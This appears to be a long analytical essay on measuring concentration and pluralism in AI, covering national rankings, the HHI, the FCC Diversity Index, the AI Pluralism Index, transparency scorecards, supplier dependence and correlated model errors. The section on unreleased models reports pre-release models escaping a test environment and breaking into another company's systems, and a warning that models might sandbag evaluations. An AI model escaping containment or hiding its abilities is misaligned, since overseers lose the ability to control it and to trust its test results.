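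India's rise to third shows how much a ranking can depend on the edition. The previous edition ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023, but the new edition ranks them sixth and seventh for the same year. The changes to the indicators are the most likely cause, though corrected data may also have contributed. India gained one place if we compare the two published rankings, but four places if we use the new edition's figures for both years. Its published score fell from 25.54 to 21.59 between editions, even though its rank improved.

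A Chinese index shows a much smaller gap between the two leading countries than Stanford's does. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports on a ranking of 46 countries by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, with Peking University. The ranking uses 41 indicators and gives the United States 78.44 and China 60.49 for 2025. For 2024, the one year for which both indices have recent figures, the American lead was about 20 points in the Chinese index and about 42 in Stanford's. The indices combine different measures, so this difference doesn't show that either team made a mistake, and the size of each gap is meaningful only within its own index.

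### Why a strong first place doesn't show concentration

A ranking of national strength can't show how concentrated AI is, because it doesn't give each country's share of the world total. The United States could rank first with 35 per cent of the world's AI investment or with 95 per cent.

Scores relative to the leader don't show how concentrated investment is. Suppose one country scores 100 for investment and every other country scores 10, meaning it invests a tenth as much. If there are five other countries, the leader has two-thirds of all investment and the HHI is about 4,670. If there are 35, the leader has 22 per cent and the HHI is about 670, even though its advantage over each rival is the same.

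Min-max rescaling also makes every country's score depend on the leader's value. In 2023, private AI investment was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China's score for this indicator would be about 12. If American investment then doubled while Chinese investment stayed the same, China's score would fall to about 6. The handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks, and in AI the United States often has the extreme value.

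A researcher can still calculate concentration from the tool's underlying data by choosing an indicator that measures an amount, such as investment, models or patents, and using the figures from before the rescaling. Internet speed and the tone of social media posts won't work, because they don't add up to a world total that countries could have shares of.

Stanford's AI Index report for 2024, for example, put world investment in AI in 2023 at about $96 billion, of which the United States had 70 per cent and China 8.1 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to about 4,970. China was second, so no other country can have had more than 8.1 per cent, and the remaining 22 per cent can add at most about 160 points. The HHI is therefore between 4,970 and 5,130, about the same as if two countries had equal shares and no others had any.

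The researcher should repeat this for each indicator and keep the results separate. Patents might be about as concentrated as investment but with China in the lead, and an average of the two would hide that. The 2024 edition contains one indicator based on the HHI, but it measures how evenly universities and companies share the production of models within each country. Its default weight is zero because only a third of the countries had data.

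### The FCC's Diversity Index

The best-known attempt to turn the HHI into an official measure of pluralism was the Diversity Index, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied to the news media. In the early 2000s, the FCC limited how many newspapers, television stations and radio stations one company could own in the same area. Courts had been pressing it to justify its ownership rules with evidence. In June 2003, the FCC voted three to two to replace its rules on owning several kinds of media with new limits based on the index.

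The FCC began with a survey of where people got their local news and current affairs. From the answers, it gave broadcast television a weight of 33.8 per cent, radio 24.9, daily newspapers 20.2, weekly newspapers 8.6 and the internet 12.5. It then divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets in a local market, added up the shares of each owner's outlets, and calculated the index as the HHI of the owners' totals.

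The equal division caused most of the problems. In a market with ten television stations, each would count for 3.38 per cent of the local media, whether it had half the viewers or almost none. In the New York area, a community college's television station counted for more than the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station together. The station received a share of the weight for television, the most heavily weighted medium, while the weight for daily newspapers was split equally between the *Times* and every small daily in the region.

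A hypothetical merger shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a market has five daily newspapers and ten television stations, and the leading newspaper has 60 per cent of the circulation and the leading station 40 per cent of the viewers. Under the FCC's method, these two outlets have shares of 20.2/5 = 4.04 and 33.8/10 = 3.38 per cent, so a merger between them adds 2 × 4.04 × 3.38 = 27 points to the index. If shares within each medium are based on audience instead, the two outlets have 12.1 and 13.5 per cent, and the merger adds about 328 points. The FCC's method would also add 27 points for a merger between a newspaper and a station that hardly anybody followed.

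The FCC defended this choice by arguing that diversity depends on which outlets are available, since audiences can switch and a station can start broadcasting more news. This argument has some merit, because a small outlet can break an important story. But the FCC ignored people's actual habits within each medium after using those habits to set the weights between media.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent the new limits back to the FCC by two votes to one. The judges didn't object in principle to using the HHI as a starting point. They rejected the way the FCC had applied it, for three main reasons:

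- **The internet had too much weight.** Much of the local news online came from the websites of newspapers and television stations, which the index already counted. The FCC had also left out cable television, and the court thought it irrational to include one and not the other.
- **Outlets within a medium had equal shares.** The court said that accepting the result for the community college would require it "to abandon both logic and reality".
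- **The limits didn't follow from the index.** They allowed some combinations of outlets that raised the score by more than others that they prohibited.

Even a perfect index would not have solved the last problem. A regulator who bases a rule on a score has to apply it consistently or explain the exceptions.

The court upheld the FCC's decision to end its blanket ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area, so the judgment wasn't a general defence of strict ownership rules. The FCC dropped the Diversity Index when it next revised the rules. After years of further litigation, it repealed the cross-ownership restrictions in 2017, and the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the repeal in 2021.

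### Ofcom's several measures

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, chose not to combine its measures. Its framework of 2015 treats media plurality as having two parts: people have access to a variety of viewpoints and actually consume them, and no single owner has too much influence over public opinion and politics. Ofcom reports several kinds of evidence for this:

- **Availability:** how many news providers people could use.
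- **Consumption:** how many people each provider reaches, its share of all news use, and how many sources each person uses.
- **Impact:** how important people consider a source and how far they trust it, among other signs of influence over their opinions.
- **Context:** matters that are hard to count, such as who controls editorial decisions.

A single share-based index would miss, for example, how many sources each person uses. In one town, 60 people get all their news from provider X and 40 get all of theirs from Y. In another, all 100 people use both and spend 60 per cent of their news time with X. The shares are 60 and 40 per cent in both towns, so the HHI is 5,200 in both, even though each person in the second town uses twice as many sources.

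Ofcom calculates one statistic that covers all media, called the share of references. It asks people which news sources they use and how often, then calculates each provider's share of all reported use. This avoids the FCC's equal division, because a station that nobody mentions gets no share. Ofcom can also calculate the statistic separately for the companies that present the news and the companies that produce it, which matters because some broadcasters buy their bulletins from other companies. It publishes the share of references alongside its other statistics and doesn't treat it as conclusive.

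Ofcom's framework has the disadvantage of setting no threshold at which plurality becomes insufficient. A company planning a merger could have calculated its score under the FCC's method in advance, but under Ofcom's it has to predict how officials will weigh conflicting evidence. This leaves more room for political pressure. Ofcom's framework still seems the better choice for plurality, because the FCC's formula precisely measured a quantity that few people cared about.

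### When to publish a set of figures

Adding measures together is safe when they share a meaningful unit. Converting different chips to H100-equivalents loses some information, but the unit is meaningful because buyers choose between those chips. A single score is also reasonable if strength in one part can make up for weakness in another and the conclusion holds under any weights a sensible critic might propose. Stanford's finding that the United States leads on overall activity comes fairly close to meeting the last condition, but the ranking of countries below China does not.

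A set of separate figures is better than a single index when the parts correspond to different harms. Plentiful compute doesn't give people a say in how a developer uses it, but an arithmetic mean of the two would let a high score for compute offset a low score for public say. Separate figures are also better when important data are missing, because readers can see a gap in a table but not in an average.

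Regulators sometimes need a yes-or-no answer, but they don't need a single score for that either. A rule could call for a closer look at any merger that crosses a threshold on at least one of several measures. The regulator would still have to defend each threshold, but it wouldn't have to decide how to weigh governance seats against chips.

Even measures that share a scale may be best reported separately. For instance, averaging the HHIs for chip ownership by company and by home country would give a number that measures neither competition among companies nor dependence on one country.

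## How the AI Pluralism Index scores producers

The AI Pluralism Index (AIPI) scores companies, laboratories, consortia and public agencies on how much the people affected by their AI systems can shape those systems. Mushkani gathered evidence on twelve producers between May and September 2025, and the conference paper with their pilot scores appeared in July 2026. The index is designed to give a range of scores where evidence is missing, so that it doesn't reward secrecy with a generous estimate. Some of the ranges in the pilot were wide.

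### Four pillars and the evidence that earns credit

The index has four pillars, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Participatory governance** covers public consultations, advisory bodies and tests by outside communities.
- **Inclusivity and diversity** covers languages, accessibility for disabled people, the make-up of the team, and whether the system works equally well for different groups.
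- **Transparency** covers release notes, governance reports and model cards, which describe a model's purpose, data and limitations.
- **Accountability** covers audits, incident reports, appeals, and ways for outsiders to report security flaws.

Only the first pillar, participation, directly measures whether affected people can shape a system. A producer with no marks for participation and full marks on the other three pillars would score 0.75. Mushkani advises buyers to set a minimum for each pillar as well as for the total. This would catch such a case, but a reader who sees only the total would miss it.

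A practice earns credit only if it leaves a public, dated document. For full credit, the document has to identify who decides, describe the process and record the outcome. A consultation qualifies if the producer publishes what people proposed and how it responded, but a general feedback form earns nothing. Private assurances to the project team don't count. Neither do documents behind a paywall or login, because the people affected can't inspect them. When a producer's public claims conflict, coders use the more conservative one.

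The index counts a language only if the producer offers at least three of four things in it: the interface, the help pages, the policies and safety information, and a channel for appeals. Automatic translation is not enough. These rules make it fairly hard to earn points through publicity alone.

### Turning documents into numbers

Coders score yes-or-no indicators 0 or 1 and graded indicators 0, 0.5 or 1. One graded indicator covers "red teaming" by outsiders, who try to make a system misbehave. A producer gets 0 if it involves no outsiders, and 0.5 if the exercise was a one-off, took place in a single region or left little documentation. It gets 1 for recurring exercises across several regions, with full reports and evidence of the changes that followed.

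Counts, such as the number of languages, follow a logarithmic rule:

score = log(1 + c) / log(1 + r), up to a maximum of 1

Here c is the producer's count and r is the 95th percentile among the producers in that release. If r is 15, then 1, 3, 7 and 15 languages score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A producer therefore gains little by adding a hundredth language. The rule does not weight languages by number of speakers, so adding Icelandic counts as much as adding Hindi.

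The reference value r can also change between releases. If it rises from 15 to 31, a producer that still offers seven languages falls from 0.75 to 0.6. Scores are therefore comparable across releases only if r stays the same, although Mushkani argues that freezing r for each version is enough.

The index also counts disclosed incidents. Mushkani sensibly doesn't penalise producers for disclosing them, since a penalty would encourage silence. But a company that had fifteen failures and disclosed them all could outscore one that had only three and disclosed them all. The fraction of incidents disclosed would be a fairer measure, but nobody outside the company knows the total.

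Each pillar then gets three scores, which differ in how they treat indicators without evidence. Suppose a pillar has n indicators, coders found evidence on k of them, and those k earned S points between them:

- Evidence score = S / n, which treats every unknown as 0.
- Known-only score = S / k, which leaves the unknowns out.
- Optimistic score = (S + n − k) / n, which treats every unknown as 1.

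The share k / n is the pillar's coverage. Each overall score is the average of the four pillar scores, and a producer with several systems gets the average of its systems' scores.

### Scoring an invented producer

Suppose a company has the following record on a shortened version of the index, with four indicators per pillar:

- **Participatory governance:** it publishes a thin summary of one consultation (0.5) and full results from regular red teaming in several regions (1). Coders find nothing on the other two indicators.
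- **Inclusivity and diversity:** it supports seven languages (0.75 if r is 15) and has a dated accessibility statement that nobody has verified (0.5). Its model card admits that it didn't compare performance across groups (0). Coders find nothing about the make-up of its team.
- **Transparency:** it has two complete documents (1 each) and two partial ones (0.5 each).
- **Accountability:** it has a well-documented process for reporting security flaws (1). Coders find nothing on audits, appeals or whistleblowing.

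| Pillar | Points | Coverage | Evidence | Known-only | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory governance | 1.5 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Inclusivity and diversity | 1.25 | 75% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Transparency | 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accountability | 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | | 62.5% | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The company gets a perfect known-only score for accountability based on a single document. If it then opened an appeals channel without promising response times (scored 0.5), its known-only score for accountability would drop to 0.75 and its overall known-only score from 0.73 to 0.67, even though users would have gained a way to complain. The evidence score would rise from 0.42 to 0.45. Publishing something can never lower the evidence score, which is a good reason to follow Mushkani's advice to use it for purchasing decisions. Mushkani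 recommends the known-only score, together with the full range, for research.

### The pilot results

OpenAI had the highest known-only score in the pilot, 0.32, and also the highest coverage, about 40 per cent. Anthropic came second with 0.20 and coverage of about 28 per cent. Stability AI, Mistral and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17. Six producers scored near 0.14: Meta, Alibaba Cloud, the non-profit EleutherAI, the research collaboration BigScience, UNICEF's Office of Innovation, and Climate TRACE, which tracks greenhouse gas emissions. The Vietnamese company VinAI scored 0.12. Median coverage was near 18 per cent, so the coders had no evidence on about four-fifths of the indicators for a typical producer.

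Mushkani's paper gives only the known-only scores and leaves the evidence scores to an accompanying dataset. But the range can be worked out roughly from the published figures, on the assumption that a producer's coverage is the same in all four pillars. If K is the known-only score and C is the coverage:

evidence score = C × K

optimistic score = C × K + (1 − C)

For OpenAI, the evidence score is 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.13. Counting the unknown 60 per cent as full marks adds 0.60 and gives 0.73.

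| Producer | Known-only | Coverage | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | 40% | 0.13–0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 28% | 0.06–0.78 |
| Typical lower-ranked producer | 0.14 | 18% | 0.03–0.85 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap too much to determine which should rank higher. Uneven coverage would shift the two ranges but couldn't separate them, because the width of a range is always 1 minus the average coverage, and ranges 0.60 and 0.72 wide must overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Two producers' ranges can be separate only if their average coverages add up to at least 100 per cent. The two highest in the pilot add up to 68 per cent, so the pilot results can't firmly establish the order of any pair.

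The ends of these ranges are unrealistic, since hardly any producer would score zero or full marks on everything it hasn't documented. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's undocumented practices were equally good, OpenAI would stay ahead unless those practices averaged more than 0.6, well above the average for what either company has documented. OpenAI's approximate evidence score is also more than twice Anthropic's. The pilot therefore supports the claim that OpenAI had published more of the kind of evidence that earns points on this index. Concluding that people had more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic would also require an assumption about both companies' undocumented practices.

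Mushkani calls the known-only score the "midpoint" of the range, which is misleading. OpenAI's known-only score is 0.32, but the middle of its range is 0.43. The middle is 0.42 for Anthropic and 0.44 for the typical lower-ranked producer. Using the true midpoints would be worse, however, because every unknown would get half marks and nearly all producers would look the same.

### Zeros, blanks and empty pillars

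The known-only score depends on a distinction that coders may find hard to make. They record 0 if a practice doesn't exist and leave a blank if they don't know whether it does. But companies rarely announce that they have no appeals process, so a coder may find nothing in either case. Suppose a producer has three well-documented practices and coders find nothing on seven others. Its evidence score is 0.3 either way, but its known-only score is 1.0 if they leave seven blanks and 0.3 if they record seven zeros.

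The pilot scores suggest that this matters in practice. The lowest mark above zero is 0.5, so if coverage is equal across pillars, a known-only score of 0.14 means that at least 72 per cent of the yes-or-no and graded indicators with evidence scored zero. Coders must then have repeatedly concluded that a practice did not exist. Mushkani's paper leaves such borderline cases to a public codebook.

The low scores may also come from pillars with no evidence. If coders find no evidence for a pillar, the known-only formula divides zero by zero and the pillar has no score. Suppose the invented company had published nothing on accountability. Its overall known-only score would be 0.64 if that pillar were left out and 0.48 if it were counted as zero. The chart of pilot results divides each pillar's score by four and stacks the pieces, so an empty pillar apparently adds nothing. With coverage near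 18 per cent, some producers may well have had empty pillars. Their known-only scores would then be partly lowered by missing evidence, which the known-only score is supposed to prevent.

### Documents and practice

Mushkani acknowledges that the index may miss good practices that producers keep private, and that producers could publish documents without changing what they do. The proposed safeguards are dated documents, credit for outside audits and incident reports, and published coverage figures. Audits probably help the most, since an auditor can see whether staff follow a procedure. Coverage figures measure how much is undocumented but not whether a document is accurate.

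Even an accurate document may describe a process with little influence. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. Every major AI laboratory now runs some form of public consultation, so running one does little to distinguish a producer.

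Mushkani's rules would exclude the emptiest of these exercises, because a producer has to show what it did with the answers. But a company could consult people in six regions about its chatbot's tone, publish every response, change the tone and expect a high mark. Mushkani cites Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have and puts consultation on the fourth of eight rungs. Scoring each practice by its rung and by the importance of the decision would bring the index closer to its own definition of pluralism, but it would also leave more to the coders' judgement, which Mushkani wants to limit.

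Strict documentation rules also favour large companies. BigScience brought together about a thousand researchers to build an open language model, but it scored less than half as much as OpenAI. Mushkani warns that the index under-represents community projects, many of which are experimental or have ended, and plans a separate register for them. Another problem is that much of the evidence is in English. Mushkani proposes looking for sources in more languages and rewarding producers that support more languages. The wider search should help coders find a Chinese company's documents, but rewarding language support changes only what counts towards a score.

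Many of these doubts would be easier to judge with reliability statistics. Mushkani says each release will report how often coders agree, how the scores correlate with other indices and how much the ranking changes under different weights. The July 2026 paper includes none of these figures and reports only the 2025 pilot. It describes the pilot as a baseline, not a definitive ranking, and invites outsiders to challenge individual codes or publish their own "shadow scores".

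### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older scorecard, provides a partial check on the pilot. It measures only what developers disclose about their main model and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train the model. A company's total is the number of indicators it satisfies.

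Wan and colleagues' index largely avoids the problem of unknowns because it measures disclosure itself. If a company publishes nothing about its energy use, it has not disclosed it, but the same silence about appeals would not show whether the company has a good appeals process. The two indices also treat admissions differently. Wan and colleagues give the point to a company that says it lacks a figure and names the supplier that has it, while Mushkani's rules change a company's score from blank to zero if it admits it lacks a practice.

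Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases. They would have agreed by chance in about 57 per cent of cases if each had said yes at random 31 per cent of the time, which matches the average score of about 31 at that stage. Their actual agreement closed about three-quarters of the gap between that rate and perfect agreement, which is good for judgements of this kind.

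The companies could then respond, and they clarified, corrected or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. For the six companies that had submitted no report of their own, the team had already searched public sources and used an AI agent to do the same. The agent found relevant information that the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. If a careful team can overlook that much, some of AIPI's unknowns are probably due to documents that its coders didn't find.

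Six companies appear in both indices, though AIPI lists Google and Alibaba as Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud:

| Company | AIPI, known-only (0–1) | Transparency Index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 46 |
| Google | 0.15–0.17 | 41 |
| Mistral | 0.15–0.17 | 18 |
| Meta | about 0.14 | 31 |
| Alibaba | about 0.14 | 26 |

The published AIPI figures rank one producer above the other in 13 of the 15 possible pairs. The Transparency Index gives the same order for nine of those 13, only modestly more than the six or seven expected by chance. Mushkani expects some disagreement, since transparency is just one of AIPI's four pillars, and OpenAI could be ahead on the other three. The date of the evidence is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both teams worked from roughly May to September 2025.

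The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to explain. AIPI's coders found evidence on far more indicators for OpenAI, but Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed more. Anthropic satisfied 13 indicators that OpenAI didn't and missed only two that OpenAI satisfied, on rewards for finding flaws and the policy for deleting data. At least eight points of Anthropic's 11-point lead come from indicators about the model and its use, which are fairly close to AIPI's transparency and accountability pillars. Anthropic also led even though OpenAI had submitted its own report, while the team had to prepare Anthropic's. Companies that submitted reports scored 54 on average, and the others scored 25.

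Wan and colleagues assessed only Mistral's main model at the time, which was closed, whereas AIPI can average several systems. This difference may be a simpler explanation for Mistral's position. Mistral had scored 55 in the 2024 Transparency Index with an open-weight model.

The highest score was IBM's 95 and the lowest was 14, shared by xAI and Midjourney. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on the data, computing and other resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's score partly supports this, but a company that sells mostly to businesses has more to gain from reassuring them about its data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only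 32 and 26 despite releasing their model weights, so open weights do not guarantee a high score.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM also reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Some companies did disclose less than the year before. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider.

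Anyone measuring concentration needs information on several of the areas where companies scored lowest. Companies satisfied an average of 15 per cent of the indicators on the properties of training data, 25 per cent on usage data and 26 per cent on compute. None published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

### One open monopolist and fifty closed rivals

Mushkani's paper opens with the concern that a small set of firms and states controls AI, but nothing in the AIPI formulas counts producers or weights them by size. Consider two markets:

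| | One open monopolist | Fifty closed rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each producer | 100% | 2% |
| HHI | 10,000 | 200 |
| Effective number of producers | 1 | 50 |
| AIPI score of each producer | 1 | 0 |

The monopolist consults people in every region, acts on what they say, publishes complete documentation and pays for independent audits, while the fifty rivals do none of this. The AIPI scores are correct in both markets because the index measures only participation. But it could be wrong to infer from a rising AIPI average that control of AI is spreading.

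A merger shows the same problem. If OpenAI bought Anthropic and left both companies' practices unchanged, the combined company would score 0.26, assuming one system from each. That is the average of their separate scores, even though one of the largest independent developers would have disappeared.

The index also gives each of a producer's systems equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Suppose a company has a chatbot with 500 million users that scores 0.1 and a research tool with 5,000 users that scores 0.7. Its overall score is 0.4, although almost all its users use the chatbot. Weighting by users would give about 0.1. Mushkani could add such weights without changing the rest of the index, but few producers publish user numbers, and these are a poor guide to how many people a hiring or policing system affects.

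The Transparency Index has the same limitation. Its average score of 41 gives IBM as much weight as OpenAI. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The other ten companies average about 30, which is probably closer to what a typical user of AI encounters.

AIPI measures whether a producer has published evidence of specific ways for outsiders to influence it or hold it to account. The HHI doesn't provide this information, which can help buyers choose between suppliers. Mushkani suggests that buyers treat the index as a checklist more than a ranking, and start by looking for a process for reporting and fixing security flaws, an appeals channel with stated response times, and an up-to-date model card. A school choosing between two AI tutors could check all three without calculating a score. By the rough estimates above, a minimum evidence score of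 0.2 would have excluded both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a buyer who required even that low score might have found no leading supplier that qualified.

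## What the figures miss even when they are right

In the earlier example, five AI developers each have 20 per cent of the market and the HHI is 2,000. Even if their published figures for customers, computing and revenue were all exact, the figures couldn't show whether one of the five had a much stronger model in reserve, or whether all five depended on the same supplier. They also couldn't show whether the five models make the same mistakes, or how many people would have to cooperate to turn the systems against everybody else.

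### Models that nobody outside can use

If one of the five developers in this market kept each new model to itself for a year, the market shares could be the same as if all five released every model as soon as it was ready. The public test scores could also be the same, because outsiders can't test a model they can't use.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

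Some of these models have already had visible effects. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI's pre-release models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. These cases show that the models are capable in mathematics and hacking, but a description like "far more powerful" can't be converted into a lead in months.

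Unreleased models don't always make public rankings understate the leader's advantage over its rivals, because the rivals may be holding models back too. If "delay" means the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then:

true lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the follower's public model matches the leader's three months later. If the leader waits six months before each release and the follower waits one, the true lead is eight months. If both wait six months, the true lead is three months, the same as the gap between their public releases. In both cases, the public and regulators are six months behind the leader, which matters more to someone worried about power over society than to someone worried about competition.

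Developers could easily publish, when they release each model, the date they first used it internally. The average gap over several releases would show the typical delay without revealing technical secrets. However, these dates would not cover a model that is never released, which is the outcome staff are now debating. An independent body would therefore also need to test each developer's strongest internal model on fixed dates. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. It also warned that a model could deliberately underperform on tests to hide its abilities, so even an inspector with full access might underestimate the lead.

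### Rivals that can fail together

The five developers could each run their models on a different cloud, or all rent from the same one. The HHI by developer is 2,000 in both cases. But in the second case, which Marciniak warns about, a single technical failure or a single company's decision could stop every model at once.

Shared suppliers are common in the network that Cen and colleagues mapped. They used an algorithm to sort companies into communities that deal mostly with one another, then counted each company's partners outside its own community. In computing and hardware, Nvidia had the most, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. The links seem fairly reliable. The team checked 50 at random and confirmed 45 in full, while four had unavailable sources and one had the wrong status. But the count doesn't measure how easily a partner could replace Nvidia.

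Data suppliers can create the same problem. Scale AI, which prepares training data, worked for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of it for $14.3 billion. The other three then had a supplier nearly half owned by a competitor, although none of the four had gained or lost a customer for its models.

To measure this, a researcher could count independent supply routes. A route is a complete set of suppliers that can deliver a service, and two routes are independent if they have no supplier in common. The count involves four steps:

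1. Choose the service and the period, for example keeping a hospital's AI assistant running for a week.
2. For each model that could do the job, list the suppliers it needs during that period.
3. Treat suppliers as one if a single event could stop them all, such as an order from the same government.
4. Find the largest number of routes that share no supplier.

Suppose the hospital can use four models with equal market shares, so the HHI is 2,500. Models A and B run only on cloud X, model D runs only on cloud Y, and model C can run on either. There are two independent routes, such as A on X and D on Y, because a third would need a third cloud. If C and D also ran only on X, there would be only one independent route, but the HHI would still be 2,500. When each route has one supplier per layer, the number of independent routes equals the smallest number of suppliers whose failure would block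 every route, by Menger's theorem.

The number of independent routes to AI can depend on the period measured. Suppose a hospital can use cloud X or cloud Y, and both buy their chips from Nvidia. The hospital has two routes this week, since installed chips keep working. Over five years it has only one, because both clouds will need new chips.

Counting routes also ignores capacity. Suppose model C splits its work equally between the two clouds and neither has spare capacity. If X fails, Y can handle only D's work and half of C's, or 37.5 per cent of the total. The share of service that would survive the worst single failure is therefore worth publishing alongside the number of routes.

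A new contract can add a route to a model and create a new dependence at the same time. Cen and colleagues' data include a report that OpenAI now serves its models through Google Cloud as well as other clouds. This protects OpenAI's customers from a failure at Microsoft but makes OpenAI more dependent on Google, a rival developer. According to another entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client needs a larger one, so IBM and OpenAI are not independent routes for that client.

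### Different companies, similar answers

Models can also fail together without sharing any supplier. In a hypothetical case, the five developers sell software for screening job applicants, and five employers each use a different product and interview the top quarter of applicants. If the products rank people independently, an average applicant has a 0.75⁵ chance, or 24 per cent, of being rejected by all five employers. If all five products produce the same ranking, the chance is 75 per cent.

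Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched about 33 and 13 per cent of the time.

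Ownership predicted these similarities poorly. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

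Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. With 20 firms each choosing a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. But 20 perfect judges of the same job would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75 per cent. The exclusion rate therefore measures how much the firms agree, not whether they are wrong.

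The baseline for errors is just as hard to choose. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two unrelated models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right. They would both be right or both be wrong 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A baseline calculated only from their overall scores, which are 50 per cent each, would put this figure at 50 per cent.

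*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tests this explanation on similar leaderboard data. Once the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But this correction can hide real similarity. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the correlations shrank to the level of noise, because the correction treated questions that all of those models got wrong as hard. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so studies should report results under several baselines.

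Estimates of the correlation between the same two companies' models can differ widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions.

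The forecasting result is weaker evidence than it looks. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two models picked probabilities between 0 and 100 per cent at random, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The right baseline for skilled forecasters is harder to calculate, but it is well above zero.

Open-ended requests have no correct answer to compare with. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 such requests and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, taking 50 answers from each model per request. Answers from DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, so even models from rival countries can give much the same answers. The current version of the paper calls the similarity between unrelated answers only a reference point, not a matched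 baseline, which concedes part of the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity was still two to three times as common as their stricter baseline predicted. Rewording the request helped a little. When they asked for an unusual metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. They tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

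### Counting distinct models and missing views

The Vendi score converts a measure of similarity between models into an effective number of distinct models. It is 5 for five completely different models and 1 for five identical ones. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is about 1.9, even though the effective number from market shares is still 5. The score depends heavily on how similarity is scaled. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, so scores based on raw text similarity would make almost any market look uniform.

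A measure of similarity is better if it predicts shared failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of answers from 38 models, because two answers with similar structure make a smaller file together than two unrelated ones. They corrected for length and character frequency. Pairs of models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests, though the correlation was modest (−0.22). Teams of five models with high Vendi scores gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams.

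Adding more copies of one model doesn't add much independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

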